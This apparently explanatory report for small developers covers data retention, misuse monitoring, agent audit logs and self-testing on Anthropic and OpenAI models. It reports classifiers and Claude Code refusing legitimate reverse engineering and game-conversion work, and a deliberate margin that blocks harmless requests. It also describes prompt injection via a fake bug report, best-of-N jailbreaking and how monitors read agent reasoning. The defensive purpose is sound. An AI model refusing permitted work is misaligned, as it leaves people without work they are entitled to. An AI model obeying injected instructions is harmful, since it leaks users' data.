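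The team can add a similar check itself. The credential broker that adds the team's API key could block any call to the file or batch addresses. It would also have to inspect the list of tools in each ordinary request, because hosted code execution uses the same address as a normal message.

A team with zero retention also can't get the batch discount, so a nightly Claude Opus 5.5 review of one job's actions costs 96 cents instead of 48, unless the team arranges the prompts for caching.

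### From the June rule to the November beta

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and made them the first Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the category as models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and pose a higher risk if misused. Anthropic required 30-day data retention for both models on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

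Many large customers had already negotiated zero-retention agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned them that the new rule overrode those agreements for any traffic sent to the two models. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms found the models hard to adopt, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

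Forrester also noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order on voluntarily sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and possible government visibility were now close together. The matching period is weak evidence for this, because the order, as Forrester describes it, concerns access to models before release, and Forrester cites no case of the government receiving customers' prompts.

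In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still considered retention essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI didn't do the same. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding the same kind of misuse without giving its staff access to customers' content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) implicitly contrasts this approach with some recent releases that required customers to let their provider keep sensitive material.

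About two weeks later, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider globally important. Eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready.

Both systems have now reached customers. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by the AI consultancy Convective. On 24 November, Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported that the first customers had received Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It is in public beta on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS,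 Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

The outcome of this dispute made little difference to most independent developers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the June rule changed nothing for organisations without zero retention, because Anthropic already kept their data.

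### Finding misuse across many requests

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters the kind of attack both companies want to find: someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. An honest administrator could ask any of these questions, but together they may suggest that someone is preparing an attack.

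Anthropic gives a more mechanical example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can't detect the repeated attempts.

Convective describes how OpenAI's system handles such cases for a customer with ZDR:

1. Automated filters check each exchange as it happens.
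2. If a filter refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the response.
3. It writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon S3 or Azure, where the customer has to leave them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record, but no copy.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together. If they find a problem, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives its category and severity.
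5. The customer investigates in its own systems, and may show OpenAI the content if it wants to appeal against a penalty.

Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of activity in storage that the customer controls. It checks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users wanted. When it finds any of these, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team handles the case from there. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the safeguards.

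| | Ordinary retention for Covered Models | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | All prompts and outputs, for 30 days | A rolling window of activity | Referred or sampled exchanges, for 30 days |
| Where | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
| Which of the provider's staff can read it | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | None | None, unless the customer shares it |

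OpenAI's method stores less of the customer's text, but it could also miss more attacks. Suppose it sampled one in twenty of the exchanges that didn't look suspicious, and an attacker spread the work over 40 requests that each looked harmless. The system would have a 40% chance of storing fewer than two of them, which is too few to compare. A higher sampling rate would catch more attacks but store more of the customer's text. Clues in OpenAI's index may also reduce the number of missed attacks.

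Both companies promise that their staff can't read the content, but their software has to read it to analyse it. Privacy therefore depends on that software doing only what the company says it does. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper.

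Remote attestation, in which a computer supplies cryptographic proof of which program it is running, can give outsiders better evidence. Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are a problem because a proof about one version of a program does not apply to the next.

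### Weighing detection against exposure

Providers have a strong reason to keep some record. As the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked about 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

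Small developers could benefit from this monitoring too. If someone stole the two-person team's API key and used it in an attack, every request would carry a valid key. A system that compared those requests with earlier weeks' requests might detect that a key used for an email assistant was now being used to scan networks. Without this monitoring, the team might learn of the theft only from its bill or a suspended account.

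However, storing prompts gives intruders and courts another place to look for the user's email. If the team had 20 customers who each ran one job a day, the provider would hold 30 days of jobs, or 600, at any time, including every email and source file the assistant had read. Some of the team's customers may also have promised to tell their own clients which companies store the clients' data. Large businesses have raised this burden with Anthropic.

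Anthropic has reduced the risk from its own staff, who by default can't read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them, for example after a safety flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic says it does not use the data for training without permission. These controls do little about a court order, which could require the company to preserve or hand over whatever it holds. If it had kept no copy, it would have nothing from past jobs to hand over.

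Gogia says that moving the record to the customer's own storage also moves the work of keeping and investigating evidence to the customer, which suits a bank with a security department. A two-person team would have to protect up to 30 days of its customers' encrypted mail, manage the keys and find time to investigate alerts. If it left the storage open to the internet and the keys in a settings file, its customers would be worse off than if Anthropic had kept the data. The team would also have to keep the storage credentials out of the assistant's sandbox, so that a hijacked agent couldn't read other customers' records.

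The safest choice for this team is often to use a model whose provider doesn't require a stored copy of the data, and to keep none. If the team needs a Covered Model, ordinary retention by Anthropic may be safer in practice than a store the team runs badly.

### What a developer without an enterprise contract can get

Any commercial customer can use Fable 5.2 under the ordinary 30-day retention rule. To use it without Anthropic keeping the data, the team could apply for the temporary ZDR arrangement or for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but either application is unlikely to succeed.

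The temporary arrangement is for eligible customers' "own internal business applications". The email assistant is a product for other businesses, so that wording doesn't cover it. Certain products may offer the arrangement to their own eligible business customers, but only under terms agreed with Anthropic. A developer who wanted Fable for her company's private code would have a better case, though she would still have to be eligible. She can use a form to ask Anthropic to consider her.

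Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also has a request form. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form does not guarantee access, and it gives no minimum size or spending that an applicant could check beforehand. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because Anthropic charges nothing for the system and the customer pays only its cloud provider. 600 jobs would take only about five gigabytes of storage, even if it held every resent request in full.

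OpenAI's route starts with approval for zero data retention (ZDR), which also goes through its sales team. To use Private Safety Processing, the customer then has to set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR on a particular model from an approved customer by written notice and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers. No human reviews this content unless the law requires it. OpenAI may instead let staff review content that its filters flag if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

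Neither company offers these arrangements on its personal subscriptions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, and OpenAI's zero data retention excludes Free, Go, Plus and Pro users. Someone who connects her own agent to a ChatGPT plan may save a lot of money, but she can't get zero data retention for the mail the agent reads.

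A provider has good reason to vet customers before it agrees to keep no record of their requests, because without those records it is less likely to discover later that a customer was an attacker. But in a sales conversation, the provider judges whether a company is worth a salesperson's time as much as whether it is honest. Anthropic lets eligible organisations accept its standard HIPAA terms in the Claude Console without negotiation. It could offer ZDR in a similar way to small developers who prove their identity and accept lower usage limits.

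A team that obtains ordinary ZDR can still use Fable for part of its work. An administrator creates a new workspace, turns on 30-day retention there and accepts the extra terms, while the other workspaces keep zero retention. The assistant could then read mail in a zero-retention workspace with Opus 5.5, which is not a Covered Model, and edit code in the new workspace with Fable. The mail run would pass the coding run only a fixed form describing the bug.

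This division fails if the team also uses Fable to monitor the mail run. The monitor has to read each proposed email to judge whether it contains stolen data, and Anthropic would then retain that text for 30 days. The team therefore has to choose between a stronger monitor and a weaker one that leaves no copy. For most mail, Opus 5.5 seems the better choice, with a rule that a person approves anything sent to a new address.

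### The same models through a cloud provider

Amazon Bedrock gives independent developers an easier way to get zero retention, at least for models that Anthropic doesn't cover. A customer can choose the `none` setting, which stores nothing, without asking a salesperson. AWS then rejects any request to a model that requires retention.

AWS gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data it does not retain under any setting. Before choosing a newer model, the team should query the model's allowed modes to check that they include `none`. It should also set the mode in every region it uses. A company can add a rule that stops its developers from choosing a more permissive mode later.

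If the developer leaves the mode at its default, AWS may keep data for safety checks, depending on the model, even if the developer has turned off storage in the Responses API. When this happens, AWS has a stored response that the developer can't retrieve.

On Bedrock, Fable 5 and 5.1 require a mode called `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may read them. An older setting let AWS share this text with the model's maker, but AWS now calls it a legacy option and shares nothing under it, so Anthropic doesn't receive the text. Anthropic again decides whether the team is eligible to use Fable on Bedrock without any retention.

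Other cloud routes differ mainly in which company handles the data:

| Route | Who handles retained data from Covered Models | Zero retention for other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | On request, for the whole organisation |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | On request |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | The customer sets it, if the model allows it |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | On request |
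| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Under Google's own rules |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Set for each Azure subscription |

OpenAI's models are also available through Microsoft Azure. Microsoft approves zero retention for a particular Azure resource, and the approval then covers all requests to that resource. Features such as agents, file uploads and threads may still store data, and so may the customer's own application logs.

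For the email assistant, the simplest arrangement is to use a non-covered Claude model on Bedrock with retention set to `none`, while the team runs the mail tools and sandbox itself. This needs no enterprise contract, but the monthly credits from a Max plan can't pay for it. The team also can't use Fable this way, and the only lasting record of what the model read and did is the one the team keeps.

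## How much of an agent's behaviour can its developer record and check?

If the email assistant sends a customer's files to a stranger, the two-person team will need a record to work out what happened. A useful record contains the exact text the model received, the name of the model that answered, every tool call and its result, every approval, and whatever reasoning the provider returns. The team's harness already handles most of this, but providers hold back the reasoning, and some steps that run on their servers can leave gaps in the rest of the record.

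### What the harness can save by itself

A harness that resends the whole conversation with each call already has the exact input. To save space, it can store each message once, along with a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) of each complete request. For the 40-turn job, this cuts the stored text from 1.96 million tokens to 88,000, and a reviewer can still rebuild any request and check it against its hash. If the team uses OpenAI's stored responses or Anthropic's message threads, the harness sends only what is new, so it has to save each piece as it goes.

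Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have to return the complete call for any tool the team runs, because otherwise the harness couldn't run it. None of them sees whether a user clicked "approve", so the harness has to record that, along with what the user saw. An approval means little if the screen showed an email's subject line but not the settings file pasted below it.

Each response from Anthropic and OpenAI includes the name of the model that produced it. The harness should save that name alongside the name of the model requested, since the two can differ. Ansari (2026) compared the providers' documentation in *Beyond Training* and found that all three also return token counts for each request. Google Cloud customers can also turn on logs of who accessed which data. For models that other companies supply through Google, they can save requests and responses to their own database if they use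 a regional address.

A team can't fill gaps in its record of a task by running the task again. Developers can't change Claude Opus 5.5's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, so a second run may take different steps from the first.

### Reasoning that developers pay for but can't read

Current models from Anthropic and OpenAI work through a problem in text before they act. That text might show that the assistant mistook the instruction in the fake bug report for a real support request, or that it found the instruction suspicious and followed it anyway. Developers pay for this text at the same rate as output.

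According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. On Opus 5.5 and other recent models, the reasoning field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness must send back unchanged during a tool task so Claude can continue where it stopped. OpenAI also offers summaries on request, sometimes only after the organisation has verified its identity, and returns the reasoning encrypted when it doesn't store the response. Ansari counts Google among the providers that let developers inspect some reasoning.

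McCanna, a developer, looked for this reasoning in his own Claude Code logs and found a 600-character signature but no text. He thinks developers should know this before they "promise anyone an audit trail".

Anthropic also summarises the notes that some Claude models write between tool calls about what they have found and will do next. *Fable 5 as an agent*, a forum post from June 2026, complained that developers could not opt out of these summaries and that only Amazon's guide to Bedrock mentioned them. Anthropic now documents the notes as "progress updates". They are blank by default, but developers can request a summary of a sentence or two. The model gets its full note back on the next call in either case. The models write fewer of these notes in long chains of tool calls, where a reviewer would need them most.

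Anthropic says that summaries of a model's reasoning prevent misuse. OpenAI limits where developers can reuse encrypted reasoning, partly to guard against distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output. Raw reasoning would be valuable for distillation because it shows the steps as well as the answer. The restrictions make commercial sense, but they apply equally to a team that only wants to investigate a leak. If that team asks the model to write out its reasoning in an ordinary reply, Anthropic may refuse the request on Opus 5.5 and several other models and label it `reasoning_extraction`.

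A monitor can stop the assistant from mailing a settings file to an unknown address without seeing the model's reasoning. The reasoning would help more when an action looks ordinary, such as forwarding an invoice to the address in the assistant's notes. The raw text might show that the model had noticed the supplier's address change, a detail a summary could easily omit. Even raw reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it may not reflect what produced the model's action. In a theoretical analysis, Ansari rated reasoning traces adequate against two of twelve kinds of adversary, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. The twelve kinds combine three levels of ability with four roles, such as user or deployer.

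A stronger Claude model may be able to use reasoning that the developer cannot read. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.2 can read Opus 5.5's encrypted reasoning, but Haiku 5.5 cannot. The team could therefore send Fable the assistant's whole conversation unchanged, report the proposed email as "held", and ask at the end whether to release it. Fable would then have Opus's full reasoning when judging the email.

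Anthropic provides this compatibility for switching models during a task, so the team would have to test whether it works for monitoring. The monitoring request would have to keep the assistant's instructions and tool list, because changing them invalidates the reasoning. The monitor would therefore read the attacker's text from the same position as the assistant, so the same trick might work on both.

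### Compaction, search and substituted models

The provider's servers may alter or add to a conversation before answering a request. When Anthropic's servers compact a long history, they return the result in the response, and the harness sends it back with the next call. OpenAI adds a compaction item to its output. In both cases the developer can tell that compaction took place, but can't always tell what it kept. Liu calls this "audit opacity" and recommends documenting how a harness compacts conversations.

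A small team can keep both the summary and the history it replaces readable in its log by having its harness request the summary as an ordinary reply. A 3,000-token summary costs six cents on Opus 5.5.

Providers may also drop old reasoning from a conversation. OpenAI does this when a developer switches to another model family, for example, and lists what it removed in the `input_transformations` response field. Anthropic returns no error when it drops reasoning that the new model can't read, so the harness has to log the switch itself.

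Hosted search leaves a better record because Anthropic returns the search results and fetched pages in the response. The team should save this text, since a website can change afterwards. The harness receives the text only after the model has read it, so the harness can record a malicious page but can't keep the model from seeing it. According to Anthropic, administrators have been able to reduce this risk since October by restricting web fetching to chosen sites or turning it off.

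The record can also be wrong about which model did the work. Several Claude models have safety classifiers, filters that can decline a request. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Heloir Yan, reports that in Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 passed declined requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user. API customers instead get a refusal by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, it arrives as a normal response, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and a category that names the policy area.

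If a classifier declines a monitor's request, the harness gets a success code but no verdict. This is dangerous for a monitor, which has to read suspicious text. The harness should hold the email, as it would after a rate-limit error.

According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, developers can ask the company to retry declined requests on another model, and it then annotates the response. The substitute usually must continue without the first model's reasoning, because older Claude models can't read it. Developers who would rather control the retries themselves can copy the approach of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool. Inspect tries up to three substitutes in order and, if all decline, reports the refusal with its details.

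OpenAI handles suspected hacking differently in Codex and on its API. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex sent requests that looked like hacking to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in that field. Users saw a notice, and the logs named the model that answered. On the API, OpenAI may instead suspend access to certain models, and requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`.

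Some of a provider's safety checks appear in a developer's logs only as a delay. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may hold back a streamed response while it runs further checks, and then send it normally. A harness that logs response times would record the pause, but the developer couldn't tell from the log whether a safety check or a busy server caused it.

### Tools for an ordinary API key

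Providers sell several tools for watching agents, and an independent developer can use roughly half of the ones below.

| Tool | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry export from the Claude API | Sends a trace of each model call and tool use to a monitoring service | API customers, in public beta |
| Telemetry from the Agent SDK | Sends traces, measurements and events to the developer's own collector | Anyone who runs the SDK |
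| Anthropic's usage and cost reports | Break down tokens and spending by model, workspace and key | API and Enterprise customers |
| Google Cloud's audit logs | Record administrative actions and, if turned on, access to data | Google Cloud customers |
| Inference hooks | Let a company's own server block a prompt before Claude reads it | Claude Enterprise customers |
| Anthropic's Compliance API | Retrieves past chats, files and session transcripts | Claude Enterprise customers |
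| OpenAI's Compliance API | Exports past activity | ChatGPT Enterprise customers |

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for describing what a program did and how long each step took. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced an export of traces in this format on 14 October. A developer enters a destination in the Claude Console, and Anthropic's servers send it traces that include timing, token counts and identifiers. These traces don't depend on the harness. If an attacker took over the harness and switched off its log, Anthropic would still report every call made with the team's key, provided the attacker couldn't change the destination.

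Anthropic's Agent SDK sends its telemetry from the developer's machine, so a hijacked harness could interfere with it. Anthropic lets developers send the telemetry to a collector they run themselves, which keeps it away from outside monitoring companies.

Inference hooks let customers block requests as well as record them. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server run by the customer or its security vendor and waits five seconds by default for an "allow" or "deny". A denied prompt never reaches the model. Customers can also have tool calls checked before they run. If the server fails, Anthropic either blocks the request or lets it through unchecked, depending on the customer's settings. The security firm Mint Security wrote in August that Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers configure filters but ran the checks themselves, and that OpenAI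 had no equivalent check for ChatGPT Enterprise.

Anthropic excludes API customers from inference hooks, but the two-person team loses little. Its harness sits between the user and Claude, so it can run the same check before each request. The harness can also do more than Anthropic's hooks, which can't edit a prompt and never receive the standing instructions. For example, it can remove a card number and send the rest of the prompt. The exclusion matters more to someone who uses Anthropic's apps on a Max plan and has no harness of her own. In Claude Code she can use client-side hooks, which Anthropic offered before it launched the server version on 5 August. These run on her own machine, so an agent with enough access there might disable them.

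A team that keeps good logs would also gain little from the Compliance API, because the API retrieves conversations from Anthropic's products that the team's harness would already have saved.

### What is left to the application

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, wrote *Beyond Training* to find out which controls are available once a model is in use. He defined 20 controls: six monitor a model's use, seven verify the evidence and seven restrict what the model can do. He rated each from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as of 22 May 2026 and a lighter survey of Amazon Bedrock. He left out Microsoft's Azure because its OpenAI service largely repeats OpenAI's own. A second rater checked seven of the controls and gave five the same rating as Ansari.

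Fifteen of the 20 controls were deployable, including token counts, request tracing, output filters and tool sandboxing. But a control counts as deployable if at least one major provider has the underlying technology in production, even if nobody has shown that it resists a determined attacker. Ansari found the controls dependable only when the company running the system cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill. The documentation also predates the OpenTelemetry export and inference hooks, so a newer survey would probably find more deployable controls.

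Most of the controls that would let an outsider check a record without trusting whoever kept it were among the five that were not ready. In principle, a provider could run a model inside protected hardware that certifies which program produced an answer. Google sells such hardware, but none of the four providers offered this certification through its model API. Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation still need more research. Providers authenticate some tool calls and traces for their own purposes, but not in a form that outsiders can verify.

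The team therefore has to trust the provider about which model answered, and its customers have to trust the team about everything else. With little effort, the team can reduce how much its customers have to take on trust by making its log tamper-evident. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and the team regularly sends the latest hash to the customer. If anyone later changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match.

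Anthropic's API can also reveal some changes to saved conversations, although Anthropic did not design it for auditors. On Opus 5.5 and other recent models, the API checks whether the text before each block of reasoning has changed. If someone edited an email in a saved conversation, the API could reject the conversation when the team sent it back. An outside auditor would often need the team's account to run this check, because reasoning from Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

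### One email task on record

The team's log might look like the one below if the assistant was fooled by the fake bug report and a monitor caught it. The task number links every event that one prompt sets off, like the identifier described in Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

| Field | Entry | Can the team fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | No. 1042, customer 17, started 09:02 | Yes |
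| Input | Instructions (version 12), tool list, user's request, eleven emails, hash of each request | Yes |
| Model | Asked for Opus 5.5; Anthropic reported Opus 5.5 | Yes, on Anthropic's word |
| Proof of which model ran | Blank | No |
| Reasoning | Short summary and an encrypted original | Summary only |
| Tool call | Send the settings file to an outside address | Yes |
| Source of the address | Email 7, the bug report | Yes, if the harness searches the earlier text |
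| Monitor | Haiku 5.5: block | Yes |
| Approval | User saw the whole message and refused, 09:04 | Yes |
| Result | Email not sent | Yes |
| Compaction | None | Yes |
| Provider's safety checks | No refusal; one slow response | Only what Anthropic reports |
| Provider's stored copy | 30 days, under the terms | No, only the policy |

This record shows what the assistant tried to do, but not why the model obeyed the email. The reason affects which remedy the team should choose. Clearer instructions might help if the model mistook the email for a real request, but would help less if it recognised the trick and complied anyway. Without the model's reasoning, the team has to test each change on similar emails to see which works.

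### Keeping a log without keeping everyone's mail

A complete log undoes much of what zero data retention achieves, because the team keeps a copy of the data even though the provider does not. The log may also contain secrets, because when the assistant opens the settings file, its contents are logged as a tool result. They include the payment key unless a credential broker has kept it out of the file.

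Exporting traces can create another copy of the data. Anthropic notes that once it has delivered the traces, the receiving service holds that data under its own rules. A team that has promised its customers zero retention should keep message text out of the traces or send them to a collector it runs itself.

The team can reduce the conflict by deleting the text early and keeping only an outline. For example, deleting the text after 14 days instead of 30 would more than halve the number of jobs whose text is on file. The outline could consist of times, model names, tool names, hashes, verdicts and approvals, which take up little space and reveal much less about anyone's mail.

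The team could also leave the emails out of the log. The harness would record each email's identifier on the mail server and a hash of its text. If something went wrong, a reviewer would ask the user for the email and use the hash to confirm that it was the same message. But if the user or an attacker with access to the mailbox had deleted it, the team would have no copy of the injected instruction. Sender addresses are easier to protect. The harness can replace each one with a code computed using a secret key, so that the team can still find every customer who received email from the same attacker.

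The harness should make these changes in the log, not in the live conversation. Anthropic returns an error to some accounts if they alter text before a block of reasoning and keep the reasoning. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI instead removes the reasoning and continues. If the model doesn't need a card number, the harness should remove it before the first request.

Short log retention makes delayed attacks harder to trace. In the invoice fraud, a seven-day log might no longer contain the malicious email when the team starts looking for it. The team should therefore keep a record of how each of the assistant's notes was created, including the source email, for as long as the assistant can read the note.

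## Can developers test and train their own defences without losing access?

The two-person team has to attack its own assistant to find out which change would have stopped the fake bug report. The team might write 300 emails with hidden instructions, run the assistant on each and count how often it tries to send the settings file. Anthropic runs similar tests before a release, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. But those tests didn't use this team's tools, instructions or approval screen.

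### Attacking one's own agent

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has separate rules on breaking into computer systems and on getting around Claude's own safeguards. The first forbids looking for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, but exempts lawful testing "on systems you own or operate". The team owns the harness, the sandbox and a test mailbox, so it may attack all three.

The rule on Claude's safeguards has no such exemption. Without Anthropic's prior authorisation, users may not bypass them "by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)". The team's test emails are prompt injections, but forwarding a made-up key to the team's own address may not be a harmful output. The rule seems aimed at people who want Claude to write something it should refuse, such as malware. But Anthropic doesn't spell this out, and its monitoring systems could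 flag 300 slightly different malicious emails as best-of-N jailbreaking.

The team can reduce the risk by using fake secrets and its own addresses, and by writing injections that ask for ordinary actions, such as forwarding a file. It should get written permission before running any test meant to defeat Claude's safety training.

Many useful tests don't need a model. The team can feed its harness a scripted tool call that emails the settings file to a stranger, then check whether the harness holds the call. This tests the sandbox, the credential broker and the approval rule as if the model had already been fooled. It uses no tokens, and no provider's usage rules apply.

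### Which security requests the filters block

The team may also want Claude's help in finding weaknesses. These requests are subject to safety classifiers, which Anthropic trains to sort security requests into four categories. Anthropic published the list below for Fable 5 and says that it may change. The examples show how the categories apply to the team's work.

| What the team asks Claude to do | Anthropic's category | Intended result on Fable 5 |
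|---|---|---|
| Fix a known flaw in the harness | Benign | Allowed |
| Work out from the logs how an attack happened | Benign | Allowed |
| Find flaws that other models could also find | Low-risk dual use | Often allowed, but Anthropic blocks "a large fraction" |
| Break out of the assistant's container | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
| Write a working exploit for a flaw in a library | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
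| Write malware to test the monitor | Prohibited | Blocked |

The team can therefore ask Fable to repair its sandbox, but not to attack the sandbox to see whether it holds.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin on Opus 5.5 is temporarily larger too, while Anthropic works to reduce false alarms.

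According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected services. They can therefore react to text the user never typed, which can distort the team's results. If a test email contains attack code and a classifier stops the request, the assistant will seem to have resisted the injection, even though a politely worded one might still have fooled it. The team should count these refusals separately.

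### The blocked reverse-engineering projects

In the autumn of 2026, these filters stopped people who were trying to modify their own televisions with Reverse Engineer Anything, a tool that connects Claude Code or Codex to programs for taking software apart. Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions without its source code. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) includes owners' accounts of using AI to revive devices that manufacturers had abandoned and to remove surveillance advertising from smart TVs. Then Claude Code began refusing to decompile programs, and OpenAI restricted or banned some Codex users' accounts.

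OpenAI banned one user who had been working on Samsung televisions, citing "cyber abuse". *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* dates the first reports of such bans to 12 October. Two weeks later Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that a fix was coming.

Anthropic's filters had a milder effect. When a classifier flags a security request on Fable or Opus 5.5, Claude Code reruns it on the older Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user switches back, according to *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen found no official ban on reverse engineering at either company.

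Anthropic did explain a separate restriction introduced at about the same time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee, said two new sentences in Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5.5 discourage it from copying other people's games. The reason was intellectual property, and Osmani said original games should still work.

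This rule also affected people who believed they were entitled to do the work. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own copies. Claude Code kept working on these projects until he asked it whether the new rule affected them. It then refused, even in new sessions, and Anthropic's support bot told him that the policy had no exceptions. A commenter fairly objected that owning a copy of a game doesn't give the client the right to have it reproduced.

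Osmani's explanation doesn't account for the blocked decompiling. The security classifiers are a more likely cause, and they also flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of his own game. Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how they classify this kind of work. Its Fable 5 list includes reverse engineering of malware as a benign use, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and tells professionals to apply for access.

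The classifiers apply both to the team and to a company that hosts unmodified Claude Code. A sentence in Claude Code's prompt doesn't reach the team's assistant, because the team writes its own standing instructions and calls the API directly. The company would get such a change to the prompt without warning, and Constantin found no mention of this one in the changelog.

Reverse engineering would also help an auditor learn how Claude Code decides which commands to approve. But Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services", which appears to rule out this kind of audit.

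### Who can get fewer blocks

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the security filters for people who prove who they are and describe their work. Since October it has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Attacks on systems such as power grids, with the owner's permission |
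| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Plans | All paid plans and the API | Enterprise and the API | Enterprise and the API |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, with delays | None |

An independent researcher or open-source maintainer can therefore get Defense Access on a Pro plan, with a government ID and perhaps a live selfie. Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later under an earlier version of the programme. The newsletter suggests that published work and a link to a known organisation probably helped, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

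Breaking out of a container probably requires Red Team Access, which the two-person team has little chance of getting. An in-house testing team has to show evidence of its members' skills and of a security programme, such as a SOC 2 Type II audit report or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The pair could hire a testing firm instead, but Anthropic requires that firm to join the Red Team Access programme itself and get separate approval for client work.

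Applicants also have to declare that they protect their own systems. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will accept only short-lived credentials, not API keys. Red Team Access also requires controls on outgoing network traffic. Unlike Anthropic's subscription rules, these rules make access depend on good security practice, and Anthropic accepts the customer's declaration as evidence. It could use the same method to reward developers who use isolated harnesses.

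Approval normally requires data retention, so a team with zero data retention (ZDR) would have to give up ZDR for this work. That matters little if the test emails are invented, and the team can assign its approval to one workspace for testing and keep customers' mail in another. On Amazon Bedrock, however, the programme is open only to organisations exempt from retention on Anthropic's strongest models, so a small team there would need to run these tests outside Bedrock.

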